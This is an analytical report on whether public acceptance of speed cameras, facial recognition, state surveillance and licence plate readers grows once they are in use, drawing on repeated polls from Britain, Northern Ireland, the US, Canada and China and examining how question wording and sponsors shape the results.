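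By 2020 the charity, now called IAM RoadSmart, was publishing answers to narrower questions. In a survey of 2,000 motorists, 82% supported automatic fines for driving more than 10 mph over the limit near schools, but only 63% supported cameras to catch the same offence on motorways (IAM RoadSmart's *Crackdown on speeding outside schools* (2020)). That 19-point difference between locations is larger than the fall in IAM's unsupportive share between 2007 and 2013.

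### Northern Ireland, and the suspicion about money

Northern Ireland's Road Safety Partnership, which runs the cameras there, has commissioned survey questions about them since 2007. The partnership began in 2003, so there are no survey results from before it started.

| Share who agree | 2007 | 2009 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2019/20 | 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras "should be supported as a method of reducing casualties" | 86% | 85% | 86% | 87% | 88% | 83% | 81% |
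| Fewer collisions are likely where cameras are installed | 70% | 65% | 68% | 72% | 73% | 76% | 62% |
| Cameras are an easy way of making money out of motorists | 49% | 52% | 50% | 47% | 47% | 63% | 56% |

Up to 2016 the questions were part of a single survey, and support barely changed. The NI Road Safety Partnership's *Public Attitude Survey 2016 Results Report* (2017) notes that over those years the partnership lowered the speed at which cameras caught drivers, and detections rose markedly. Stricter enforcement does not seem to have reduced support. But the statement used to measure support mentions reducing casualties, a benefit few people will disagree with. There might have been more opposition if the question had been blunter.

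The last two columns are harder to compare with the rest because the questions moved to a different survey in 2019, and the NI Road Safety Partnership's *Public Attitude Survey 2019/20 Report* (2020) left out people who answered "don't know". With them included, support was 79%, nine points below 2016, according to the full results from ARK, the research centre behind the survey. Disagreement was still only about 3%, but the share answering "neither" had doubled from 7% to 14%. Either support had softened or the new survey made a neutral answer easier to give.

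The NI Road Safety Partnership's *Public Attitude Survey 2023/24 Report* (2024) warns that its results are not directly comparable with those from 2019/20. By 2023 the survey had moved online, and only 15% of the households approached took part, compared with 43% in 2016. Support for cameras was nearly the same in both surveys, but belief that they prevent collisions was 14 points lower in 2023/24, and the share who thought no kind of speed enforcement was effective rose from 5% to 17%. If even part of the fall in belief is real, confidence in the cameras dropped while support for them barely changed.

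Both reports nonetheless describe perceptions of the cameras' impact as "generally positive", which is accurate for both 76% and 62% but obscures the difference between them.

Many people accept speed cameras but suspect they are used to raise money. In 2019/20, 83% of people in Northern Ireland supported the cameras and 63% thought them an easy way to make money. Even allowing for the "don't knows", at least a third must have agreed with both. In IAM's 2012 survey, 82% found cameras acceptable and 45% thought raising income was still a main reason for using them. In an Ipsos MORI survey of 2,203 adults across Britain, 57% saw cameras as revenue generators, but 70% backed automated enforcement if it reduced deaths and injuries (RAC Foundation's *Four in five people doubt speed camera effectiveness* (2018)).

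These questions measure different kinds of suspicion. People can call cameras "an easy way of making money" and still believe they save lives, and in 2019/20 82% of people in Northern Ireland agreed that saving lives was the main aim. The British Social Attitudes wording, "mostly there to make money", is a stronger criticism, and 42% of people still agreed with it in 2017, 25 years after Twickenham Bridge. Perceived motives and fairness may help explain why people accept a system, but in these surveys distrust of the motive often coexists with acceptance.

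### Maryland and Victoria

Montgomery County, Maryland, began using speed cameras in May 2007. In a telephone survey of drivers there in autumn 2014, 95% knew about the cameras, 62% favoured them, and most had received a ticket or knew someone who had. *Effects of automated speed enforcement in Montgomery County, Maryland* (2016) also attributes a 39% reduction in the likelihood that a crash caused a fatal or incapacitating injury to the programme, including later changes to the law and to how the county moved cameras around.

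A majority can evidently still favour speed cameras after seven years of tickets. But one survey can't show whether 62% was a rise, a fall or no change, and this programme had an unusually good safety record.

Two Australian surveys come closer to a before-and-after test, but of tougher enforcement, not the introduction of cameras. Researchers in Victoria, which already had cameras, surveyed drivers by telephone in 1999 before new enforcement measures began, and surveyed Melbourne drivers again in October 2002. In between, the state added camera hours, cut the margin by which drivers could exceed the limit and lowered the limit on residential streets. Drivers in 2002 were more aware of the cameras, and the researchers thought the measures were changing attitudes to speeding. This doesn't show that drivers approved of cameras more, since a driver can come to think speeding is wrong, or just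 risky, and still resent the cameras.

### Where voters have rejected cameras

American cities have held many public votes on traffic cameras, and voters usually reject them. TheNewspaper, a website that campaigns against the cameras, counts more than 1.25 million voters in twelve states (*List of Public Votes Against Red Light Cameras and Speed Cameras*). Many of the votes concern red-light cameras, which photograph cars that cross a junction on red.

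| Place and year | What the measure did | Share voting against cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, 2010 | Asked whether to continue using red-light cameras | 52.8% |
| Mukilteo, Washington, 2010 | Repealed the law allowing camera fines | 70.1% |
| Anaheim, California, 2010 | Banned cameras in advance | 72.9% |
| Cleveland, 2014 | Banned cameras unless an officer is present | 78% |
| Maple Heights, Ohio, 2014 | Went further than Cleveland's measure | 76% |
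| Tucson, Arizona, 2015 | Banned red-light and speed cameras | 65.9% |

The 2010 results come from Safety+Health's *Cities vote on red-light camera enforcement*, and the Ohio results come from Autoblog's *Voters overwhelmingly reject traffic cameras election day* (2014). Anaheim's vote was not a reversal. Its council did not want to install cameras, and supporters of the ban wanted to stop future councils from doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anaheim voters ban red-light cameras* (2010).

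Voters and campaigners, rather than legislators, drove several of these rejections. In Tucson, an all-volunteer group collected 53,000 signatures to force the council to hold the vote (*Tucson, Arizona Voters Reject Traffic Cameras*). According to the Washington Policy Center, a think tank, cities and camera companies in Washington State went to court to keep similar measures off the ballot, and most of the measures that survived became advisory. In Longview, the original proposal was a complete ban on cameras, but the measure put to voters only required advisory votes on them. It passed with 59%.

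Polls, by contrast, have found majority support for camera enforcement. Two-thirds of drivers in 14 big cities with red-light cameras favoured them, according to *Most drivers favor red light cameras* from IIHS, an insurer-funded safety institute. More recently, the AAA Foundation's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026) found that nearly three in four of over 16,000 American drivers supported automated enforcement in places with a high risk of speed-related crashes.

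The poll and referendum results can both be accurate. Referendums tend to happen where opponents are organised enough to force them, so the cities in the table aren't typical. Polls also count people who mildly approve of cameras but would never turn out to vote for them. But margins of three to one are too large to explain by turnout alone, and they make the two-thirds figure a poor guide to how people will vote on a camera ban. Polls and votes also differed on Gothenburg's road charge, though by less.

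Without a measure of support from before the cameras arrived, the votes can't show whether support collapsed afterward or had been low all along. They do show that use alone doesn't reliably produce enough acceptance to win a vote.

Bans can also last. South Euclid, Ohio, banned automated ticketing in 2011, and its voters rejected local officials' attempt to lift the ban in November 2025. People there had either become used to having no cameras or had never wanted them. The referendums had less effect nationally than their margins suggest. Autoblog reported in 2014 that the number of red-light camera programmes had fallen over two years but the number of speed camera programmes was still growing.

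### Ontario's ban

The Ontario government banned municipal speed cameras without a referendum. Premier Doug Ford had criticised the cameras for months, and on 25 September 2025 his government announced the ban, which it said would stop cities from using them "as a form of revenue" (Government of Ontario's *Ontario Protecting Taxpayers by Banning Municipal Speed Cameras* (2025)). The ban took effect on 14 November, over the objections of mayors and road safety experts (CP24's *Speed enforcement cameras officially banned across Ontario* (2025)). The law, Bill 56, required every municipality to end its programme (City of Mississauga's *Just because there are no speed cameras* (2025)).

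In polling before the ban, most Ontario drivers supported speed cameras in at least some places. A March 2025 survey of 1,500 Ontario drivers for the motorists' association CAA found 73% support, according to RED FM's *CAA survey finds 73% of Ontarians support speed cameras* (2025). AutoTrader's *CAA Survey Shows 73% of Ontarians Support Speed Cameras* (2025) specifies that this support was for cameras in school zones or near community centres, which is narrower than support for speed cameras in general. Support was this high even though the share of drivers who had received a camera ticket had risen from 17% to 23% in a year (Narcity's *A new Ontario driving study*).

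Liaison Strategies polled 800 Ontarians after the announcement but before the ban became law. Valentin (2025) reports in *Ontario* that most disapproved of the decision and nearly two-thirds would support cameras if cities used them only in school zones. In the same poll, Ford's party had a large lead. As with Governor Hochul and New York's road charge, voters could disagree with a leader's policy without changing their vote.

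The poll result most helpful to the government came from Abacus Data in November, when 50% of respondents preferred measures such as speed bumps, better signs and more police enforcement, and 33% preferred cameras (CP24's *Ontario invests 210m in traffic calming measures to replace speed cameras* (2025)). Because respondents were choosing between tools, the 33% doesn't measure how many wanted to keep the cameras. Someone who would rather have a speed bump outside a school may still prefer a camera to nothing.

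In December, after the cameras were gone, Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025) found that 49% of Ontarians thought removing them was the wrong move and 38% thought it was the right one. Supporters of Ford's Progressive Conservatives backed the ban, while three in five people in downtown Toronto opposed it. The polls used different questions, so the drop from 73% in March to 49% in December doesn't show that support for cameras fell.

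## Has wider use of facial recognition and state surveillance made people accept it?

Repeated surveys don't show that wider use has made people more accepting of facial recognition or state surveillance. Americans were about as willing to ban police facial recognition in 2026 as in 2025, and their acceptance of government surveillance fell over the same year. Over five decades, American support for state surveillance has risen and fallen with attacks, leaks and changes of president, while much of the surveillance continued. British police use live facial recognition in more places than they did in 2019, but polls from then and now are too different to show whether support has grown.

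The periods before and after deployment are harder to define here than for a road charge, because police may try out facial recognition for years and intelligence agencies start programmes in secret. Measuring a change in acceptance therefore depends heavily on whether pollsters kept asking the same question.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed 4,109 adults about facial recognition. Of these, 49% supported police use with appropriate safeguards, and 55% wanted restrictions on it, according to *Facial Recognition* (Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues, 2020). The survey also found that 67% opposed the technology in schools and 61% opposed it on public transport.

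Police have since started using facial recognition on public transport. In February 2026 the British Transport Police began a trial that moves between stations and has included Victoria on the London Underground. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, also reports that London's Metropolitan Police plans fixed cameras in the West End and Soho. In a 2026 Opinium poll cited in the same article, 70% of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition.

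The 49% and 70% figures are not directly comparable because the first is national and the second covers only London. "Some use" also includes people who would accept the technology for only one narrow purpose. More than half said police should use it only where there is a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, so at most about a third of Londoners support it without those conditions. The 2019 question also included safeguards, so part of the gap could reflect a real rise in support, but how much is unknown.

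A second survey from 2019 shows how much wording alone can change the answer. Steinacker and colleagues asked people in the UK whether they accepted facial recognition "in public", without mentioning police or safeguards, and offered a neutral option. Only 39% accepted it, 33% opposed it and 27% were neutral. Two surveys in the same year differed by ten points, so a 21-point difference between different populations seven years apart is weak evidence that attitudes changed.

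The London poll could also support opposite headlines. Two-thirds of respondents worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, 62% were concerned about how police would store images of faces, and half saw a risk of racial bias. Jaffer's headline was about these concerns, but a police force could have led with the 70%. Face Int, which commissioned the poll, sells what it calls "privacy-first" facial verification, so it benefits from findings that the technology is popular and that people want a careful supplier.

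Repeating the 2019 question about public transport would be a better test, because a majority opposed that use before it began. The station trial has so far given passengers little reason to change their minds. After six months, no alert had led to a confirmed match, and the arrests officers made during the operations came from other police work. Opinion may still have changed, since support for Stockholm's road charge rose even among people who saw no benefit from it.

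### Police facial recognition in the United States

At least one American polling question has been repeated exactly. YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025) and *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) asked separate samples of about a thousand citizens whether they would support banning law enforcement agencies from using facial recognition. Support for a ban was 42% in 2025 and 43% in 2026, while opposition was 36% and then 35%. Given the margins of error, opposition to a ban can't have grown by more than about four points.

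The poll covers only one year, and police had been using the technology long before 2025, so it can't show whether opinion changed when they started. More than a fifth of respondents were unsure each time, and an incident or a campaign could still move them either way.

Older figures don't extend the series. Steinacker and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which more than half of American adults trusted police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 36% for technology companies and 18% for advertisers. That question measures trust, and someone can trust their local police and still want a ban. In 2020, the press reported a wrongful accusation based on a facial match, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and IBM gave up the technology. Those events could have tested whether acceptance ratchets, but without answers to the same question from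 before and after them, nobody can tell how much they reduced support.

In 2026 YouGov also asked about the government's use of facial recognition on citizens in public. Of those surveyed, 57% thought the government was already doing this, and 32% thought it was doing it to them personally. Yet only 9% said it was always acceptable, while 52% accepted it only when the person was under investigation for a crime, and 26% said it was never acceptable.

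A live system can't easily meet that condition. To find one suspect in a crowd, the cameras have to scan everybody's face, including the faces of people nobody is investigating. The British Transport Police says it immediately deletes images that don't match its watchlist. Some of the 52% might accept that, but the question doesn't separate them from any who wouldn't. An agency that counted the whole group as supporters of live facial recognition would overstate its support.

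### Why a country with more cameras and more acceptance doesn't prove habituation

Comparing countries might make up for the shortage of repeated surveys. If people become more accepting of facial recognition as they get used to it, acceptance should be highest where it is most common. Steinacker and colleagues raise this possibility, citing earlier research that found people were most likely to accept the technologies they knew best. Their survey of 6,633 people in August and September 2019 found that acceptance was highest in China.

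| | China | UK | Germany | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in public | 50% | 39% | 37% | 35% |
| Oppose it | 22% | 33% | 39% | 38% |
| Trust government institutions "a lot" | 61% | 10% | 23% | 10% |
| Think it increases convenience | 65% | 20% | 22% | 30% |
| Think it increases surveillance | 27% | 53% | 62% | 52% |

The pattern disappears when China is excluded. Germany had adopted facial recognition more slowly and on a smaller scale than the other countries, which Steinacker and colleagues connect with its history of oppressive surveillance states. Yet acceptance among Germans was between that of the British and the Americans, and all three figures were within four points of each other. If familiarity drove acceptance, Germans should have been clearly the least accepting.

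The one remaining country, China, differs from the others in several ways. Chinese respondents were about six times as likely as British or American ones to trust their government a lot. That trust could explain their acceptance even if they had not grown used to surveillance. Acceptance could also have led to wider surveillance, since a government that expects little resistance has less reason to hold back from installing cameras.

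Respondents in different countries may have had different uses of facial recognition in mind. Commercial smartphone apps that use it were widespread in China, and nearly two-thirds of respondents there associated the technology with convenience. Only 27% thought it increased surveillance, about half the share in Britain or the United States. Some Chinese respondents were probably thinking of their phones, whereas German respondents were more likely to be thinking of the police.

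Chinese respondents may not have felt free to answer honestly. In China, 7% declined to say how much they trusted the government, compared with 8% in the United States, but a cautious person could give a safe answer instead of declining. Half of the Chinese respondents said they didn't know whether their government had ever used surveillance against its own citizens in a negative way, a higher share than in any other country surveyed. That could reflect caution, censorship of the relevant news, or both. The survey also recruited people through mobile apps in return for small rewards, which probably made the samples younger and keener on technology than the general population.

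Steinacker and colleagues found that in all four countries, people who saw facial recognition as a threat to their privacy were much less likely to accept it. The published analysis doesn't include how often respondents had come across the technology, so it can't test whether people accept it more as they get used to it either.

In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 601 people in China, Europe and the United States to rate three kinds of traffic surveillance. In the first, human operators watch the footage. In the second, AI analyses it and picks out violations. The third adds roadside screens that show offenders' faces and names, which China has used against jaywalkers. Chinese respondents accepted the AI versions more than Europeans or Americans did, but people in all three regions liked the human-operated cameras best and the public shaming least. Chinese respondents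 therefore ranked the screens last even though their country has the most experience of them, although the study doesn't say how many of them had ever seen one. The study recruited people through online platforms and personal referrals, so its sample can't represent the populations of the three regions.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that these attitudes depend on the sector, on trust in the institution using the system and on historical legacies. All of these differ between countries, as does the number of cameras. To isolate the effect of habituation, researchers would need to survey people repeatedly in countries where deployment grew at different speeds, a comparison like the one planned for New York's road charge.

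### What a camera company's survey can establish

Ordinary video cameras are more popular than facial recognition, and one survey reports that Americans have grown more comfortable with them. A research firm questioned more than 1,000 adults in July 2026 for Axis Communications, which makes surveillance cameras. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Public Comfort With Video Surveillance Grows, But Privacy Expectations Remain High*, 58% said they were more comfortable with video surveillance than five years earlier, 11% were less comfortable, and 31% were neutral or unsure.

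The survey is decent evidence about attitudes in 2026. Only 11% of Americans feel they have turned against cameras in general, and a widespread backlash against video surveillance would surely have produced a higher figure. Most are at least somewhat comfortable with cameras, from 78% at transit hubs down to 63% in workplaces.

The Axis result is poor evidence of change, because Axis has no figures from 2021 to compare with the new ones. It relies on people's memories of their past opinions, which the Stockholm surveys showed to be unreliable. The 58% majority also includes 15% who were only "slightly" more comfortable, and someone who has never minded cameras might well choose that answer to express approval. Without this group, the share is 43%.

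AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 1,729 adults in August 2021, at almost exactly the time Axis asked people to recall. *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021) reports that most Americans still supported surveillance cameras in public places but were less positive about them than before. If comfort has increased since then, some of the increase may be a recovery from a low point.

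The longer history doesn't look like habituation either. In March 1998, 53% of Americans thought public cameras would reduce crime and 34% thought they infringed on privacy, according to a CBS News poll quoted in Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. In April 2002, seven months after the September 11 attacks, 77% approved of them. The questions differ, but the attacks are the most likely reason for the higher figure. By 2021, after nearly twenty more years of living with cameras, people were somewhat less enthusiastic.

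The age differences in the Axis survey are also hard to explain by habituation. Gen Z respondents have lived with cameras all their lives, yet they were the most likely to have avoided a place because of video surveillance (32%, compared with 6% of Baby Boomers). Young people may have other reasons for this, such as going to more protests, but if familiarity explains the overall result, as SecurityInfoWatch suggests, it should have made them more accepting too.

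Axis also published less favorable results. Two-thirds of respondents worried about false positives from AI-powered surveillance, and the same share worried about misuse of the information. People who are comfortable with a camera recording a shop may not be comfortable with software that flags shoppers as suspicious.

### American opinion on state surveillance since 1974

Pollsters have asked about wiretapping and data collection for half a century, though rarely in the same words. Marist Poll's collection includes these results:

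| Poll | What people were judging | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, 1974 | Federal wiretapping | 63% | 28% |
| NBC News, 1982 | Fewer restrictions on FBI wiretapping | 42% | 50% |
| Gallup/CNN/USA Today, April 1995 | More surveillance to prevent terrorism | 37% | 58% |
| NBC/Wall Street Journal, September 2001 | More internet surveillance | 78% | |
| Fox News, July 2003 | The Patriot Act | 55% | 27% |
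| Fox News, 2006 | Renewing the Patriot Act | 57% | |
| Pew, 2013 | Email surveillance | | 70% |

These numbers don't form a single trend. But the 41-point gap between 1995 and September 2001 is too wide for question wording to explain, and it fits the more consistent polling that Goetzen and colleagues review. In that polling, the share of Americans who saw government data gathering as a serious threat to privacy grew between 1985 and 1996. The September 11 attacks temporarily interrupted this trend.

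Support for surveillance surged in September 2001, and Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded wiretapping powers, in October. Because the surge came first, it can't be a result of people getting used to the new law.

Support for the Patriot Act barely moved once it was in force. In 2003, 55% supported it, and in 2006, 57% supported renewing it, even though the second question was about keeping an existing law, which is easier to support. Many people also had little idea what they were supporting. In 2004, 30% said they had heard nothing about the act, and in 2006 three-quarters thought the government should still need a court order to wiretap.

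The ratchet is generally hard to apply to intelligence agencies because people can't get used to a programme they have never heard of. When Edward Snowden leaked classified National Security Agency documents in 2013, the programmes they revealed had been running for years, so the leak is the closest thing to a launch date for public opinion.

Opinion since the Snowden leaks doesn't show growing acceptance of surveillance. Goetzen and colleagues report that in the months after the leaks, more than half of Americans disapproved of the government collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism. In a Pew poll quoted by Marist Poll, 55% thought the leaks had harmed the public, while 34% thought they had served it. But dislike of the surveillance has lasted. In YouGov polls, 56% of respondents in 2025 and 59% in 2026 said that collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data was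 an unnecessary intrusion rather than justified.

Americans were once fairly accepting of spying on foreigners, but support for it also fell. AP-NORC found that people consistently opposed warrantless surveillance of calls and emails within the United States, and that opposition to the same surveillance abroad grew between 2011 and 2021. By 2023, 28% supported listening to foreign phone calls without a warrant and 44% opposed it, according to SecurityWeek. The share who thought sacrificing rights and freedoms was necessary to prevent terrorism had fallen from 54% to 48% in two years.

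### A year in which surveillance seemed to grow

The two YouGov surveys offer something close to a direct test, because more Americans came to believe that surveillance was increasing.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government surveillance has increased since Trump became president | 48% | 60% |
| Collecting phone and internet data is justified | 24% | 20% |
| The government goes too far in collecting it | 43% | 48% |
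| Would sacrifice more privacy for less crime and terrorism | 42% | 34% |
| Acceptable to monitor suspected terrorists online | 84% | 75% |
| Acceptable to monitor politicians online | 66% | 54% |
| Acceptable to monitor US citizens online | 28% | 24% |

The first and third rows rose and the others fell. If surveillance made people accept it, the third row should have fallen and the others should have risen with the first. With samples this size, a change of four or five points could be noise. YouGov also slightly reworded the question about going too far and added groups to the list of people the government might monitor. But the falls for suspected terrorists and politicians, and in willingness to give up privacy, are still too large to dismiss.

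On that last question, YouGov (2025) noted a small increase from 35% in March 2017 to 42%. The increase, which could have suggested a ratchet in 2025, had disappeared a year later, when the figure was 34%.

People's acceptance of surveillance seems to depend on who is doing it. Between 2025 and 2026, disapproval of how President Trump was handling surveillance rose from 42% to 51%. The effect is clearer in the gap between Republicans and Democrats, which reverses when the presidency changes parties. Goetzen and colleagues found that in 2019 and 2020, under Trump, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to let the government collect data on everyone to look for terrorists. In 2021, under President Biden, Republicans were less willing. In an AP-NORC poll that August, 74% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats opposed the government monitoring domestic phone calls. In 2025, with Trump back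 in office, Republicans were again more accepting, and 36% of them told YouGov that collecting phone and internet data was justified, compared with 21% of Democrats.

This switch is better evidence than the overall fall in acceptance that Goetzen and colleagues report between 2019 and 2020. Their 2019 data came from Pew's survey panel and their later data from a commercial one, so the fall may reflect differences between the panels that adjusting for age, race, education and politics didn't remove. From 2020 to 2021 the panel stayed the same and overall acceptance didn't change significantly, but the parties traded places.

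### The surveillance carried on

Opinion has had some effect on policy. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks. Other powers survived even though polling on them was much less favourable. In June 2023, the Biden administration was pressing Congress to renew a law behind several major surveillance programmes while the public was broadly sceptical of them (Merchant and Fingerhut, 2023, *Democrats and Republicans are skeptical of U.S. espionage, AP-NORC poll says*). Congress renewed the law in 2024.

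By March 2026 the surveillance law was up for renewal again. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) published a poll of 1,251 likely voters in which only 12% wanted Congress to renew the powers without reforms. Another 37% wanted renewal only with limits on the government buying personal data, and 37% wanted no renewal. The pollsters told respondents that the law allows some surveillance "without a warrant", which probably reduced support for renewal, and Demand Progress put the 12% first in its summary. After more than a decade of publicity, few voters in this poll wanted the surveillance to continue unchanged, but 49% would have kept the powers in some form.

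## How did American opinion turn against licence plate readers already in use?

Americans turned against licence plate readers in 2026, after police had been using them for years. In August, a YouGov survey of 20,000 people found that 46% opposed having cameras from Flock Safety, the leading supplier, in their communities, while 38% supported them. A year earlier, a majority had reportedly been in favour. This shift is the strongest recent evidence against an acceptance ratchet. But many of the new opponents probably knew little about the cameras before that summer, so it is doubtful they had ever accepted them. Most police agencies that used Flock's cameras also seem to have kept them.

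### A network without a launch day

The technology behind licence plate readers predates modern AI; engineers in the United Kingdom developed it in the mid-1970s for terrorism investigations, according to *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center (Seets, 2026). One camera shows only that a car went by, but a network can show where the car has been over days or weeks. Flock's cameras also record a vehicle's make, model and colour, and can pick out details such as a bumper sticker or a toolbox in the back of a truck.

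The readers were common in big cities well before the controversy. The Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* cites federal figures showing that 93% of police departments in cities of a million or more people had their own systems, as did 75% in cities of 100,000 or more. Flock, founded in 2017, then spread the cameras much more widely. It told reporters it had over 120,000 nationwide, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, by the company's count in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

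Flock and its competitors don't publish camera locations, so outsiders can't easily check these figures. Volunteers map the cameras instead. By 20 August 2026 one of their maps, DeFlock, showed 133,607 readers, 82% of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026).

Flock's cameras spread city by city, without the launch date and monthly bill that had drawn drivers' attention in Stockholm. Northeastern University's *What's behind the Flock camera controversy?* describes a woman in Framingham, Massachusetts, who learned that her city's police were already using the cameras. She wasn't immediately concerned, because she took them for one more tool for catching criminals, and a poll taken that week might have counted her as a supporter.

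Some police forces surveyed residents before introducing plate readers. San Diego Police Department's *Crime & Tech* (2023) presents an online survey of 914 adults about the planned introduction of the readers in the city. Asking San Diego's residents the same questions today would allow a before-and-after comparison. The national polls can show that support fell, but because the readers were already widespread by 2025, they can't show whether support had risen when the cameras first arrived.

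### How much of the turn was changed minds?

The Washington Post, which had exclusive access to the YouGov result, made it public. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* quotes an account of the result from the technology site TechCrunch. If the "majority" in favour a year earlier means more than half, support fell by at least 12 points, which is too large a drop for sampling error to explain in a large survey.

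The account doesn't include the 2025 percentage or the wording of either question. If YouGov asked about plate readers in general in 2025 and about Flock's cameras in 2026, the company's name alone could have lowered support, because by then Flock was appearing in news stories about police misconduct. A fall in support is believable, but its size is uncertain.

Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, found a faster change. Carbonaro reports in *How Flock Cameras Could Hit Home Sales* that the share of likely voters with an unfavourable view of Flock cameras rose by 11 points in a month, while the share who hadn't heard enough to have an opinion fell by 13 points. The last row below is the remainder after subtracting those two groups, and it assumes that everyone else was favourable.

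| Likely voters | August 2026 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 41% | 52% | +11 |
| Hadn't heard enough to say | 37% | 24% | −13 |
| Remainder, presumably favourable | 22% | 24% | +2 |

New opinions could account for the entire rise. If 13% of voters formed a view for the first time, with 11 points against the cameras and two in favour, nobody else had to change their mind. At the opposite extreme, all the new opinions could have been favourable while 11% of voters switched from favourable to unfavourable. Half of the existing supporters would then have turned against the cameras in the same month that every newcomer approved of them, which is hard to believe.

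It is more reasonable to assume that newcomers split the same way as people who already had an opinion in August, about 65% of whom were unfavourable. New opinions would then account for roughly 8.5 points of the rise and changed minds for about 2.5. Among voters with an opinion, the unfavourable share rose only from 65% to 68%. These net figures don't show individual switches that cancelled each other out, but most of that month's turn seems to have come from people hearing about the cameras and disliking them.

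Support fell in the YouGov result, so newly formed opinions can't explain it in the same way. If the questions were similar in both years, some people who supported the cameras in 2025 no longer did in August 2026. Together, the two polls suggest that an existing majority weakened and that people who learned about the cameras later mostly opposed them.

All of this happened within about a year, so opinion could still recover, as British opinion of speed cameras did. Even if it does, the fall in support would be evidence against a ratchet.

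### Most people opposed the cameras, and most would keep them

The most detailed survey is *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, published in September 2026 by the National Policing Institute, a research organisation. Of the 1,435 adults surveyed, 54.4% opposed police use of the readers in their community, 34.6% supported it and 11% were undecided.

The survey also included a retention question, about what agencies should do with programmes they already have. Police1's *Survey* gives the answers:

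- 44.8% said agencies should continue, with new restrictions.
- 15.6% would keep the programmes as they are.
- About a third wanted to end them.

Police1, a news site for officers, added the first two groups together and reported in its headline that six in ten favoured keeping the programmes. That is correct, and it means that at least 15% of the whole sample opposed the cameras but chose to keep them, even if every supporter and every undecided person also chose to keep them.

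Some of that gap may be a status quo effect, but people asked about existing programmes could also choose a compromise, "new restrictions", whereas the headline question was about support or opposition. Someone who dislikes how police use the cameras now could accept a stricter version even if the fact that the programme already exists did not influence them. Only 15.6% wanted no change, and a civil liberties group could cite the same answers as evidence that nearly eight in ten Americans want the programmes restricted or ended.

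Acceptance depended heavily on what the police used the readers for. Using them to find missing or abducted children was acceptable to 88.3%, and more than 80% accepted using them to investigate violent crime or recover stolen vehicles, but only 17.7% accepted using them to monitor protests. The same camera serves all of these purposes. As with live facial recognition, finding one suspect means recording everybody, so any limit on how the readers are used has to apply to the searches, and the public has to trust officers to respect it.

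That may be why so many people want the records deleted quickly. In the survey, 53% said police should keep data unconnected to a crime for no more than 30 days, and another 21% said police shouldn't collect it at all. A Rutgers-Eagleton poll of 1,400 people in New Jersey found residents split on the readers, but 66% wanted all the data deleted after six months and 23% didn't, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026).

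People who trusted their local police were less likely to oppose the readers, but 31.6% of those who rated their own department in the top third for fairness and respect still did. They may have been worried about the network, since a well-behaved department can't control what officers elsewhere do with shared records. In the whole sample, 11.6% said that worry about the readers had affected which route they took, or whether they made a trip at all, during the previous twelve months.

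Young adults were the most opposed, with 67.6% of people aged 25 to 34 against the readers. Opposition was 40.6% among people aged 65 or older, the only age group in which supporters outnumbered opponents. As with ordinary video cameras, the people who had lived under surveillance for the largest share of their lives were not the most comfortable with it.

### Would safeguards win people back?

The National Policing Institute concludes that governance, not messaging, changes people's views. When it asked people which measure would most raise their confidence, 41.8% chose independent external audits. 57.5% said their support would increase if their police department adopted the safeguards they had picked, while 2.9% said it would fall. Accurate but one-sided messages shifted policy preferences by only −4.4 and +3.0 percentage points.

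The comparison is biased against messaging. The institute observed the small shifts, whereas the 57.5% is based on people's predictions of how they would react to safeguards they had just chosen. The Stockholm surveys showed that people are bad at judging how their opinions have changed, and there is little reason to think they are better at predicting changes. People whose support increases may also still be opponents, only milder ones.

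The finding is still useful to a police chief because it suggests that a publicity campaign would achieve little. To find out whether audits would achieve more, researchers would have to survey a city before and after it introduced them.

### Why some polls show large majorities in favour

Published figures for support range from about a quarter to more than three-quarters.

| Poll | Who answered | What they were judging | For | Against |
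|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanwha, spring 2026 | 1,000 adults | Readers, with or without strict rules | 77.9% | |
| CivicScience, during the controversy | Adults | Readers "such as Flock Safety" | 43% | 36% |
| YouGov, August 2026 | 20,000 people | Flock cameras in their community | 38% | 46% |
| National Policing Institute, September 2026 | 1,435 adults | Police use in their community | 34.6% | 54.4% |
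| Navigator, September 2026 | Registered voters | Police use of Flock cameras | about 30% | about 53% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Likely voters | Their view of Flock cameras | about 24% | 52% |

The highest figure comes from Hanwha Vision America, a company that sells cameras. 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?* reports its finding that about four in five Americans support plate readers. But 34.8% of the whole sample would support them only with strict rules and oversight. Excluding this group, support is about 43%, the same as in the CivicScience poll. Timing may also matter, because Winona Radio was already reporting Hanwha's results in May 2026, before the worst of the publicity.

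Public opinion may therefore have been much the same in the Hanwha and National Policing Institute surveys. Both include a large group of people who would tolerate the cameras under tighter rules. Hanwha counted them as supporters, but many of them probably told the institute they were opposed, because its main question was about police use without any promise of new rules.

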